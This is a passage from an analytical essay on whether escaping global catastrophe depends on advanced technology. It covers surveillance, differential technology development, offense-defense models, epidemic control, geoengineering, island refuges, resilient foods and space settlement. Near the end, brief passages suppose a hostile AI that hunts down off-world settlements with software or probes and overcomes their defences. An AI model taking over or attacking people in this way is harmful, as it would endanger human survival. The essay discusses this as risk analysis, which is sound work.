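Readers of the essay objected that Bostrom does not recommend the panopticon all things considered. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, and leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. Tabarrok replied that universal surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with a Type 1 weapon. He is right that it is not sufficient if the people in charge cannot be trusted. He says it is unnecessary because vaccines or protective equipment could work instead, but a weapon that ordinary defences could stop would not create a Type 1 vulnerability. So they disagree mainly about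 whether weapons without an adequate defence are likely. Tabarrok's alternatives are also technologies, so his argument against the panopticon does not count against the dependence claim.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worries about how long such a state could last. Totalitarian governments in the twentieth century tended to soften when a new leader took over, and their citizens could see that people lived better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no freer neighbours, and better surveillance would help it find disloyal officials before they gained power. Caplan guesses there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

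These are one person's guesses, but they help show why the choice depends on the number of capable attackers. With a thousand, the earlier example gives about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Creating a world government with a panopticon to remove that risk would be a mistake if it brought a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. With a million, catastrophe would be almost certain within a century, and many people might accept Caplan's odds. Countries could also run separate systems, which might avoid some of the danger he describes. But Bostrom thinks every country would have to take part to guard against the worst biological weapons, so a country that refused would face great pressure from the others.

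### Surveillance with guarantees

Bostrom and Nielsen both suggest ways to make surveillance less dangerous. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can use the system, and officials see only the information they need. He also argues that a carefully designed system, begun in calm times, might reduce the risk of tyranny if it kept a government from building a worse one in a panic.

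Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing that people's freedoms are at least as good as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet such companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Apple, unlike a state, cannot imprison him, and he can buy a different phone.

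Nielsen is encouraged that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, since this leaves obvious improvements to try. But he thinks surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, so competition may be the hardest improvement to make.

Cryptography already allows some checks that protect privacy. SecureDNA, a free screening service, can compare a customer's order with a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer ordered. Monitoring everyday life with similar privacy would be much harder. A freedom tag would have to recognise weapon-making from video and report nothing else, and its wearer would need assurance that it had no hidden functions. No such device exists. Making mass surveillance compatible with liberty may therefore take more new technology than making it effective, which gives the new-capability version some support. Even then,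 the guarantees would depend partly on people, since a system that requires five of seven keyholders to approve a search still relies on their honesty.

### Nielsen's friendly world

Nielsen's "friendly world hypothesis" is that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. If this is true, nobody needs a panopticon. Ordinary police work and targeted controls could be enough, and premise (3) would not be needed in the case of attacks by individuals.

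Nielsen sees a continuum between friendly and vulnerable worlds. If lone attackers posed a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, for example, catastrophe would not be nearly inevitable within a century, but the risk would still be worth reducing. He says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life and now takes the possibility of a vulnerable one seriously.

To show how a civilisation could be wrong about this, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them might be able to set the whole surface alight. The example shows that a long period of safety can come from ignorance, but not how likely a similar discovery is on Earth. Nielsen has not done the detailed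 calculations for the imagined planet.

Tabarrok tries to estimate how much reassurance we can take from past inventions. Suppose people have made a billion inventions without drawing a black ball, and that they had an even chance of getting this far. Each batch of 100,000 inventions then had about a 99.993 per cent chance of containing no black ball. If inventors were producing three billion things a year, a rate Tabarrok thinks they might reach in two centuries, the chance of getting through a year without one would be only 12 per cent. He doubts the assumption that each invention carries the same risk as those before it. Without some such assumption, the number of safe inventions so far is little evidence that the next one will be safe.

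## Defensive technology and simple protective measures

Treaties, police work and controls on materials will not prevent every attack or accident. Premise (4) is that protection against those that still occur needs advanced technology. The premise is false if simple measures such as masks and quarantine can contain the harm. It also gives little support to the dependence claim if no defence works at all, because advanced technology would offer no escape either.

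### Making protection arrive first

Bostrom set out the principle of differential technological development in 2002, and it suits people who are pessimistic about bans. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says that the order in which inventions arrive can make an important difference even if people will eventually develop everything they can. Even a ten-year ban may therefore be well worth having if a vaccine arrives before the ban ends.

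Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and Sandberg thinks they would then have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. That assumes Europeans would have shared them, but the example still shows how the same two inventions could have had a very different result in a different order.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders. They recommend considering how technologies affect one another and changing their relative timing, as governments did when they favoured low-emission energy. Efforts at responsible innovation have mostly tried to shape one technology at a time.

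Sandberg, one of the co-authors, describes three ways in which a technology can make another one safer. It can modify the dangerous technology, as electronic locks do on nuclear warheads. It can protect people while leaving the danger as it is, and he puts seat belts and airbags in this group. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as solar panels replace coal. The locks also show that protection can be delayed even after the technology exists. The American armed forces resented them, installed them slowly and may have set the codes to all zeros.

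Solar power is a more encouraging case. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. Early panels could not compete with fossil fuels, and years of deliberate support sustained them until they could.

Sandberg also explains why starting a protective project may be easier than stopping a dangerous one. It takes only one defector to break a ban, but also only one funder to start work on a vaccine. If 20 organisations each have an independent 10 per cent chance of funding it, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent.

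The principle requires people to judge in advance which inventions will be protective, and they have often judged badly. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, as when researchers make a pathogen spread more easily.

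### Active shields and defensive acceleration

Eric Drexler, whose protective machines Joy rejected, argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that every strategy for stopping research on nanotechnology and AI seemed doomed to fail. Researchers or countries that stopped on their own would leave the work to others. A treaty would need experts from each side to inspect the other's laboratories constantly. Conquering the world to enforce a ban would probably end in disaster. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* adds that a fairly cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses will almost surely be developed.

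Drexler's alternative was the active shield, an automated or partly automated system "designed to protect without threatening". One example was a defence in space that would fire only at a massive group of missiles and could not tell which side had launched them. No general could use it to attack or to blockade space, and other countries could inspect the design. But an attacker who knew the rule might evade the defence by launching missiles in small groups.

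Drexler came close to claiming that escaping technological catastrophe requires new capabilities. He wrote that nobody had suggested a plausible alternative to active shields against the dangers of nanotechnology. But he also wanted activists to press for selective delay, and open institutions with checks and balances to develop the shields. Forty years later, nobody has built the self-copying machines he feared or the shields against them, so his argument remains untested.

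Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a broader proposal in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) to speed up progress on protective tools in physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the spread of reliable information. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic". He objected to relying on bans mainly because whoever controls a dangerous technology on everyone else's behalf may abuse that control. Better air filters and safer software protect people without putting anyone in charge.

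Buterin did not think defence would always be enough. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he favoured being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time to prepare. This restraint would itself need new hardware, because industrial AI chips would have to stop working unless international bodies renewed their authorisation every week.

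Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, speeding up both sides equally would favour the attacker. Whether they are right depends on the weapon and on how much each side invests.

### How investment shifts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

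A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Take a system with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army cannot guard a whole border, so an invader can concentrate on a weak point. France had fortified only part of its eastern border when Germany invaded in 1940. A defender with enough troops can hold every point strongly, and the invader loses the advantage of surprise.

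The defender eventually wins in these models because fully protecting a point defeats any attack there, and the defender has enough resources to fully protect every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at each missile. On average, a quarter of the missiles will get through, which is 2.5 out of 10 but 250 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever deploy enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. This helps explain why Wiesner and York saw no technical solution to a nuclear attack on cities.

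Later work on cyberattacks gives reasons for caution about the idea that defenders eventually benefit as both sides invest more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which the attacker's AI can weaken the defender's AI. The more the defender has invested, the more there is to weaken, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as spending grows. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest. Large technology companies probably will, but many other organisations may not.

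These models do not show whether technology will favour attack or defence overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that this question is not very useful, because the sensible aim is to push the balance towards defence wherever it now stands.

### Who pays for protection

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that markets are good at providing safety when customers can see a danger and are exposed to it themselves. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, sales never recovered and rival companies learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safer for customers but damaged the ozone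 layer.

Protection against a global catastrophe is mostly a public good, because people benefit whether or not they pay. Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion in losses worldwide each year. A country that would suffer 5 per cent of those losses gains only $500 million, so it has no reason to pay for it alone.

Governments can correct this. In 2020 the American government committed more than $10 billion to COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, so that companies could build factories during the trials. But governments also neglect cheap equipment. The United States used up much of its emergency stock of respirators in the 2009 influenza pandemic and, for political rather than technological reasons, had still not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

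Buterin has supported new ways of funding public goods. Nielsen welcomes such experiments but thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved the problem of making protection profitable. Until someone does, inventing a defence will not guarantee that people have it when they need it.

### Stopping an epidemic with simple measures

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Unlike a defence against missile attack, a defence against infectious disease can succeed without stopping every infection. An outbreak shrinks as long as each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

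Imagine a disease in which each case infects three others. Suppose masks cut transmission by 30 per cent, better ventilation by another 30 per cent, and staying at home when ill by 35 per cent. If the measures work independently, each case now infects

3 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.96

others. The outbreak shrinks without a drug or a vaccine, although none of the measures stops even half of the infections.

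But the margin is very thin. If each case infects 0.96 others, the number of new cases takes about 15 rounds of infection to halve, or two and a half months if each round lasts five days. If people tire of staying at home and that measure cuts transmission by only 25 per cent, each case infects 1.10 others and the outbreak grows again. If each case would infect six people without any measures, it still infects 1.91 with the original combination.

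Simple measures stopped the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease for which doctors had no vaccine or proven drug. It spread from southern China to nearly 30 countries and territories. Hospitals isolated patients, officials traced their contacts, and Taiwan alone quarantined more than 130,000 people. In July the World Health Organization announced that the outbreak was over, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. In 2004 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, and isolation and tracing stopped it again.

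Scientists used modern laboratories to identify the SARS virus, but the early tests were unreliable and officials mostly relied on symptoms, interviews and quarantine. SARS is therefore a good counterexample to premise (4), and it involved the kind of accident that restraint might not prevent.

### Why silent spread matters

Christophe Fraser and colleagues explained in *Factors That Make an Infectious Disease Outbreak Controllable* (2004) why these measures worked so well against SARS. Besides the number of people each case infects, R₀, they considered the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them, θ. If isolating sick people prevents a share i of the transmission that happens after symptoms appear, each case still infects

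R = R₀ × [1 − i × (1 − θ)]

others. Even perfect isolation leaves R₀ × θ, because nobody isolates a person who seems well. The table applies this to five diseases. The values of θ for the first four are close to those that Fraser and colleagues used, and the values for COVID-19 come from later studies. The infection numbers are round figures for illustration.

| Disease | New infections per case | Share before or without symptoms | New infections left after perfect isolation |
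|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | Up to 11% | Up to 0.3 |
| Smallpox | 5 | Up to 20% | Up to 1.0 |
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 30–50% | 0.6–1.0 |
| HIV | 3 | 80–100% | 2.4–3.0 |
| COVID-19, early strains | 3 | 45–60% | 1.4–1.8 |

People with SARS usually became most infectious only after they were seriously ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. Influenza is harder to control than it looks in the table, because real isolation is never perfect and the disease spreads so fast that contact tracers struggle to keep up.

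Quarantining contacts can prevent some of the silent spread. If 45 per cent of transmission is silent, the lower figure in the COVID-19 row, and isolation prevents 90 per cent of transmission after symptoms, tracers would have to prevent nearly two-fifths of the silent transmission to make the outbreak shrink. A well-staffed health service might manage that with a few hundred cases, but could hardly do so with a few hundred thousand.

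### Smallpox and COVID-19

Smallpox caused an easily recognized rash, had no animal host and spread little before symptoms appeared. It still infected at least ten million people a year when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against it in 1967. The campaign used a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. Health workers gave it with a two-pronged steel needle that held a drop of vaccine between its prongs, and they could learn to use the needle in minutes.

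Organisation made these tools much more effective. When vaccine ran short in eastern Nigeria, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, instead of trying to reach everybody. Other countries adopted this method. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses, while the United States led much of the fieldwork. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977.

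The smallpox campaign is strong evidence against the new-capability version, at least for a disease with these features. It partially supports the existing-capability version, because freeze-drying the vaccine required some modern industry. But Jenner's vaccine was 170 years old by then, and several richer countries had eliminated the disease before the freeze-dried vaccine was available.

COVID-19 was much harder to stop with simple measures. New Zealand closed its borders, traced contacts and imposed strict lockdowns, and by the end of 2021 it had recorded only about 50 deaths among five million people. Most countries failed to copy it, and few had the advantage of being remote islands. New Zealand could not stay closed indefinitely, and it reopened in 2022 after most people had been vaccinated.

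Britain and the United States began mass vaccination in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in the first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), using more cautious assumptions, estimated that they prevented about 2.5 million by late 2024. Even the lower estimate is good evidence for the comparative version, since simple measures could keep people alive for a time, but vaccines gave them a much better way out of the pandemic.

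### What an engineered pathogen could change

An engineered pathogen might combine easy transmission, spread without symptoms and a high death rate, which rarely occur together in nature. Someone could also release it in several cities at once, leaving contact tracers no small initial outbreak to contain. Existing vaccines might fail. Nielsen cites mousepox, which researchers accidentally made far more lethal. Later work produced a form that was deadly even to vaccinated mice. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make such an attack harder but could not rule it out.

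If each case infected six others and 60 per cent of transmission came from people without symptoms, perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would still leave 3.6 new infections per case. A disease that started with 1,000 cases, each infecting three others every five days, would in theory run out of people to infect in about 70 days. CEPI, an international vaccine organisation, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat, which would be too late without other measures.

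Simple measures and new vaccines therefore work best together. If people could limit each case to an average of 1.1 new infections, the number of cases in each five-day round would grow from 1,000 to about 6,700 in 100 days and about 300,000 in 300 days. A faster vaccine would save many lives, but only if people had slowed the disease in the meantime.

Better masks might considerably slow the spread of a disease. A well-fitting reusable industrial respirator can remove at least 90 per cent of the particles its wearer would otherwise inhale, and it works even if nobody has identified the pathogen. If everyone wore one outside the home, and a quarter of transmission happened at home, a disease that would otherwise cause three new infections per case would cause 0.98, which is too few to sustain an outbreak. A disease that would otherwise cause six would still cause 1.95, and its outbreak would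 keep growing. To stop it, people would also need to keep sick relatives apart, ventilate their homes or, in the worst case, withdraw to refuges.

Respirator filters need modern industry, but factories already make them, so they support the existing-capability version of the claim and count against the new-capability version. However, nobody has tried to equip a whole population with respirators and train people to use them. Premise (4) is false for diseases like SARS and uncertain for those like COVID-19. It is most plausible for a pathogen that spreads faster than either and is harder to detect, in which case the new technology might have to be a vaccine available within weeks.

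Nielsen also considers dangers that no defence could counter, which he calls "dominant" recipes for ruin. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he finds implausible. He takes more seriously a self-copying machine or organism that is easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection against such a danger would be to keep people from discovering it, so premise (3) would replace premise (4).

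### When a technological fix works

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defended technological solutions to social problems in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He argued that persuading millions of people to change their behaviour is slow and uncertain, so changing their situation is often easier. He gave the example of the intrauterine contraceptive device, which requires one decision instead of a daily one. Vaccines likewise require fewer decisions than masks, which people must choose to wear each time.

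Another of Weinberg's examples was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large wars less likely by making them too terrible to fight. But the bomb replaced one danger with another that has lasted ever since. Weinberg accepted that technological fixes were often incomplete and could create new problems. He thought they could buy time for social change but did not expect them to replace it.

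Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three tests for technological fixes in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008), which Sandberg summarises. First, the technology should embody most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. Second, people should be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Third, research should improve an existing standard technical core, because entirely new tools may take too long or never work.

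Vaccines do well on all three tests. They act directly on the body's defences, researchers can count how many people fall ill in a trial, and new vaccines can adapt methods that have worked before. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed quickly partly because scientists had already spent years studying messenger RNA and related coronaviruses. But doing well on the tests doesn't guarantee a vaccine for every disease. Researchers have tried for about four decades to make one for HIV, without success.

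A better sensor does badly on the first test if a treaty is failing because rivals distrust each other. The tests therefore support Weinberg's view for many diseases, but they give less support to the idea that inventions can settle political conflicts. The third test is also a problem for the new-capability version, because the fixes most likely to work are those that need the least new technology.

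### Solar geoengineering and termination shock

Some defences would have to keep running for a very long time. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. A fleet of high-flying aircraft could produce a similar effect continuously.

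Reducing sunlight to cool the planet does only moderately well on Sarewitz and Nelson's tests. It lowers the temperature directly, but the carbon dioxide remains and keeps making the oceans more acidic. Scientists could measure the temperature, but countries might disagree about what it should be and blame the programme for droughts. The method would also need new aircraft designed to carry large loads high enough. If it became cheap, one reckless country might start alone. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises against developing any form of the method that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate.

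Particles put into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight fall out within a year or two, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a large programme stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had been preventing would appear within a decade or two, an effect climate scientists call termination shock. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira (2007) found that the world could then warm up to 20 times as fast as it was warming at the time. Crops, forests and cities would have much less time to adapt than if the programme had never started.

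A war or pandemic that stopped the flights could therefore cause a second disaster, a combination Seth Baum and colleagues (2013) called a "double catastrophe". If the chance of a long interruption were 0.1 per cent a year, a programme that had to run for 200 years would have an 18 per cent chance of one. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine (2018) argued that the danger is easier to manage than people often assume. Countries could keep spare aircraft in several places and would have some months to restart before much warming returned. They could also end the programme gradually, and if it had produced only a little cooling, a sudden stop would cause only a small shock.

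These precautions rely on lasting institutions as well as aircraft. Gradual withdrawal is also safe only if countries have cut emissions or removed carbon dioxide from the air in the meantime. Before anyone starts the cooling, governments can still limit warming with treaties and existing energy technology. If they use the cooling as a reason to keep emitting, their successors will have to keep the aircraft flying, so the defence itself will make them dependent on advanced technology.

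## Surviving a catastrophe: refuges, food and settlement in space

People can still try to survive a nuclear war that begins despite treaties, or a disease that spreads despite masks and quarantine. Some researchers would rely on remote islands and on food that needs little sunlight. Others think only self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth would be enough. The choice matters for premise (4), that protection against what restraint fails to prevent needs advanced technology, because remote islands, unlike space settlements, already exist.

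### Whether survival is an escape

Preventing a nuclear war, living through one and rebuilding afterwards are different achievements. Let h be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and e the chance that it kills everyone or leaves the survivors permanently unable to recover. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe is then

h × e.

Treaties lower h. Refuges and food stores lower e but leave h as it was.

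*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) cites a rough estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year. At that rate, if one in 100 such wars caused human extinction, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. If refuges cut the share of wars that did so to one in 1,000, the chance would rise to 90 per cent, but people would also live through about 100 nuclear wars. So refuges could make extinction less likely without preventing catastrophes, by the lower threshold of several million deaths.

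Survival without recovery would not be enough for Bostrom, who counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Survivors who did recover would eventually regain the weapons that had nearly killed them, so something else would still have to lower the hazard rate.

### Island refuges

An island can close its borders to keep out a disease, and the surrounding sea moderates a sudden drop in temperature. The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson proposed a method for ranking island refuges in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020) and applied it to 20 island states. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), they combined 14 international indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored highest, at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58.

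COVID-19 provided a partial test. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which regions could withstand global catastrophes, reports about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194 elsewhere. Islands did better even though their health systems were generally less prepared. But closing a border does little good if the disease has already arrived, and Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that they had not explored how quickly each government could do so.

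Boyd and Wilson then studied nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* (2022), they applied a severe scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot, to the food production of 38 island nations. Only five could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. Australia could feed another 85 million people. These figures are from the preprint, and some changed slightly during peer review.

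They also compared eight islands on 13 factors that might help a complex society survive, including energy, manufacturing and political stability, and averaged each island's ranks. Australia again came first and New Zealand second. These averages can mislead, because a society may collapse for lack of one essential thing.

New Zealand could run short of diesel in a catastrophe. It imports all its refined fuel, having closed its only refinery, and moves almost all its food by road. The milk powder it now exports could supply about 90 per cent of its people's calories in a nuclear winter, but lorries would have to collect the milk and deliver the powder. Without preparation, other crops would not make up for a loss of milk powder. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, the country's current output of frost-resistant crops could not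 feed everyone.

New Zealand also lacks the factories to make many spare parts. Boyd and Wilson think the country could fall back to farming at an eighteenth-century level, which would make recovery much harder. Toby Ord had earlier written that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology and institutions.

New Zealand could reduce these weaknesses with existing equipment and supplies, such as fuel tanks, electric lorries, biofuel plants and spare parts, if it bought them before a catastrophe. Island refuges therefore support the existing-capability version of the dependence claim if the aim is to preserve an industrial society. Merely keeping humanity alive on islands may require hardly any advanced technology. Jehn and colleagues think that some islands, such as Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, could maintain traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe.

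Jehn and colleagues conclude that nowhere on Earth is resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Australia comes closest, but it would still need trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target. They also find that advanced technology can be a weakness. When Russian hackers disrupted Ukraine's electricity grid, engineers could run it by hand, which may be impossible with a more modern grid.

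### Food without sunlight or industry

Islands could shelter only a small share of humanity. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an American research organisation, studies how to feed everyone else. Rivers and colleagues, most of whom work there, simulated ten years of the same severe nuclear winter, in which world crop production falls by about 89 per cent. They calculated the share of the world's people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

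| Measures, added one after another | Without food trade between countries | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste, and most animal feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing, with people's needs always ahead of feed and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| Five "resilient foods" | 68% | 109% |

The first measures on the list mostly involve organisation, and without trade they more than triple the number of people who could eat. Adding trade to these measures raises the share of people who could eat by 18 percentage points, and adding the new foods instead raises it by 17, but adding both raises it by 58. This is partly because some countries could produce more food than they need, and without trade the surplus would not reach people abroad.

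One of the five food options is to move potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed to the tropics. Another is to grow seaweed, which tolerates cold and weak light. Farmers could also grow crops in cheap plastic greenhouses. Converted paper mills could turn wood and straw into sugar, and new factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas. None of this needs a new invention. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds no life-threatening deficiencies in diets built from such foods, provided there is enough of them.

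The difficulty is making enough food in time. To supply a tenth of humanity's calories, the seaweed farms would have to expand by 2,100 square kilometres a day. That would take 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope daily, about 300 times what factories were producing in 2016. The greenhouses would cover more than three times the area of France. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that the bacteria could meet the whole world's protein needs only after 2.5 to 4.5 years.

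Rivers and colleagues think this expansion would require $30 million to $300 million of research and pilot projects before the disaster. That is very little compared with the possible benefit, but nobody has shown that any of these industries can grow so fast. The model also leaves out fighting, hoarding, frozen water pipes and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seeds. The researchers therefore treat their percentages as an upper limit, especially without food trade.

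Trade could easily fail. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022 after far smaller shocks. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that a severe loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries. An agreement to keep trading might save about as many people as all five foods and would need no new equipment, but governments would have to honour it while their own citizens were going hungry.

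The nuclear winter might be milder. Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would produce about 30 million tonnes of soot, a fifth of the amount in the severe scenario. With 27 million tonnes, American food production would fall by about 59 per cent instead of 99 per cent. Simple measures would then be much more effective.

A catastrophe that destroyed industry but did not block sunlight would require different preparations. A worldwide cyberattack or a very deadly pandemic might shut down electricity grids for months, and factories could not then make greenhouse plastic or protein from gas. According to Jehn and colleagues, regions that already farm with little fertiliser or pesticide would probably keep their present yields. Countries would do best to maintain both this kind of farming and food production that depends on industry, since the equipment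 that would save people in a nuclear winter could be useless in a long blackout.

### The argument from independent copies

Turchin and Green point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that the large number of islands makes it more likely that at least one will offer protection. Supporters of space settlement apply the same reasoning to planets. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* that the best refuges would be isolated, self-sufficient and independent of the Earth's surface, which could mean underground or in space.

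Suppose n settlements each have an independent chance q of being lost in a given century. The chance of losing them all is qⁿ. With five settlements and a 20 per cent chance each, it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about 0.03 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance, c, of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once. The total becomes

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0503,

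or about 5 per cent, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of it. Five more settlements would make no noticeable difference. Reducing the shared danger from 5 to 4 per cent would do more good than any number of extra settlements.

Spreading out would still be a large improvement, because Earth alone would face a 24 per cent risk on the same assumptions. But the settlements have to be independent. If the other four relied on Earth for spare parts and failed whenever Earth did, the separate risks alone would give a 20 per cent chance of losing everything, the same as for Earth by itself. A reader of Matthew Rendall's essay on the subject pointed out that a dependent settlement could still help if it outlasted a temporary disaster on Earth, because its people could return afterwards.

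Distance gives a settlement on another planet very good protection against an asteroid or a volcanic eruption, which would not strike both planets at once. It would also protect a self-sufficient settlement from a nuclear winter on Earth, and a voyage of several months would give travellers time to notice that they were ill before they arrived. Distance is much weaker protection against threats that can be transmitted as information or can pursue people. A hostile AI could send software at the speed of light, or send machines, and an enemy settlement could send missiles.

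### Whether settlement would come in time

Thorstad's doubts about space settlement, in *High risk, low reward*, follow from this division. Ord puts existential risk over the coming century at one in six, with only one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in 1,000 from climate change. If settlement removed both completely, the total would fall from 16.7 to 16.6 per cent. Ord attributes much of the rest to engineered diseases and AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a machine able to control all life on Earth.

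Thorstad accepts that settlements around other stars might have years to prepare for a danger spreading from elsewhere, but establishing them would take many millennia. If the risk were 20 per cent a century, the figure he uses as an example, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving five thousand years, and even a two-century wait would be dangerous. His objection is therefore strongest against people who already think the present risk is very high.

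Rendall replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that not every settlement has to be safe. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and might refuse all contact with other worlds, in which case they would not receive harmful messages. If there were enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority survived in this way.

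Suppose one of the five settlements in the earlier example becomes a hermit, isolated well enough to have an even chance of avoiding the shared disaster. The risk of losing everyone falls from 5 to 3 per cent. With ten hermit settlements, each with an independent even chance, it falls to about 0.03 per cent. But those chances would probably not be independent, because an AI that could get past one settlement's defences could probably get past the others' too.

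Isolation would also be hard to maintain. Rendall notes that even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. A reader objected that a hostile AI could kill the settlers without radio contact by sending a probe, since today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought that few attackers would have a motive to hunt down an isolated settlement, and that the settlers could see an attack coming. The reader answered that an AI might want their planet's resources.

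Rendall also suggests that some settlers might give up modern technology and survive for a long time. Another reader doubted that people could live on another world without technology at least as good as today's. This is surely true within the solar system, where nobody could breathe the air except on Earth. So Rendall shows that Thorstad may have dismissed settlement too quickly, but Rendall's most promising cases are far in the future, and all of them would require settlers to enforce their own isolation for centuries.

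### Whether expansion would add danger

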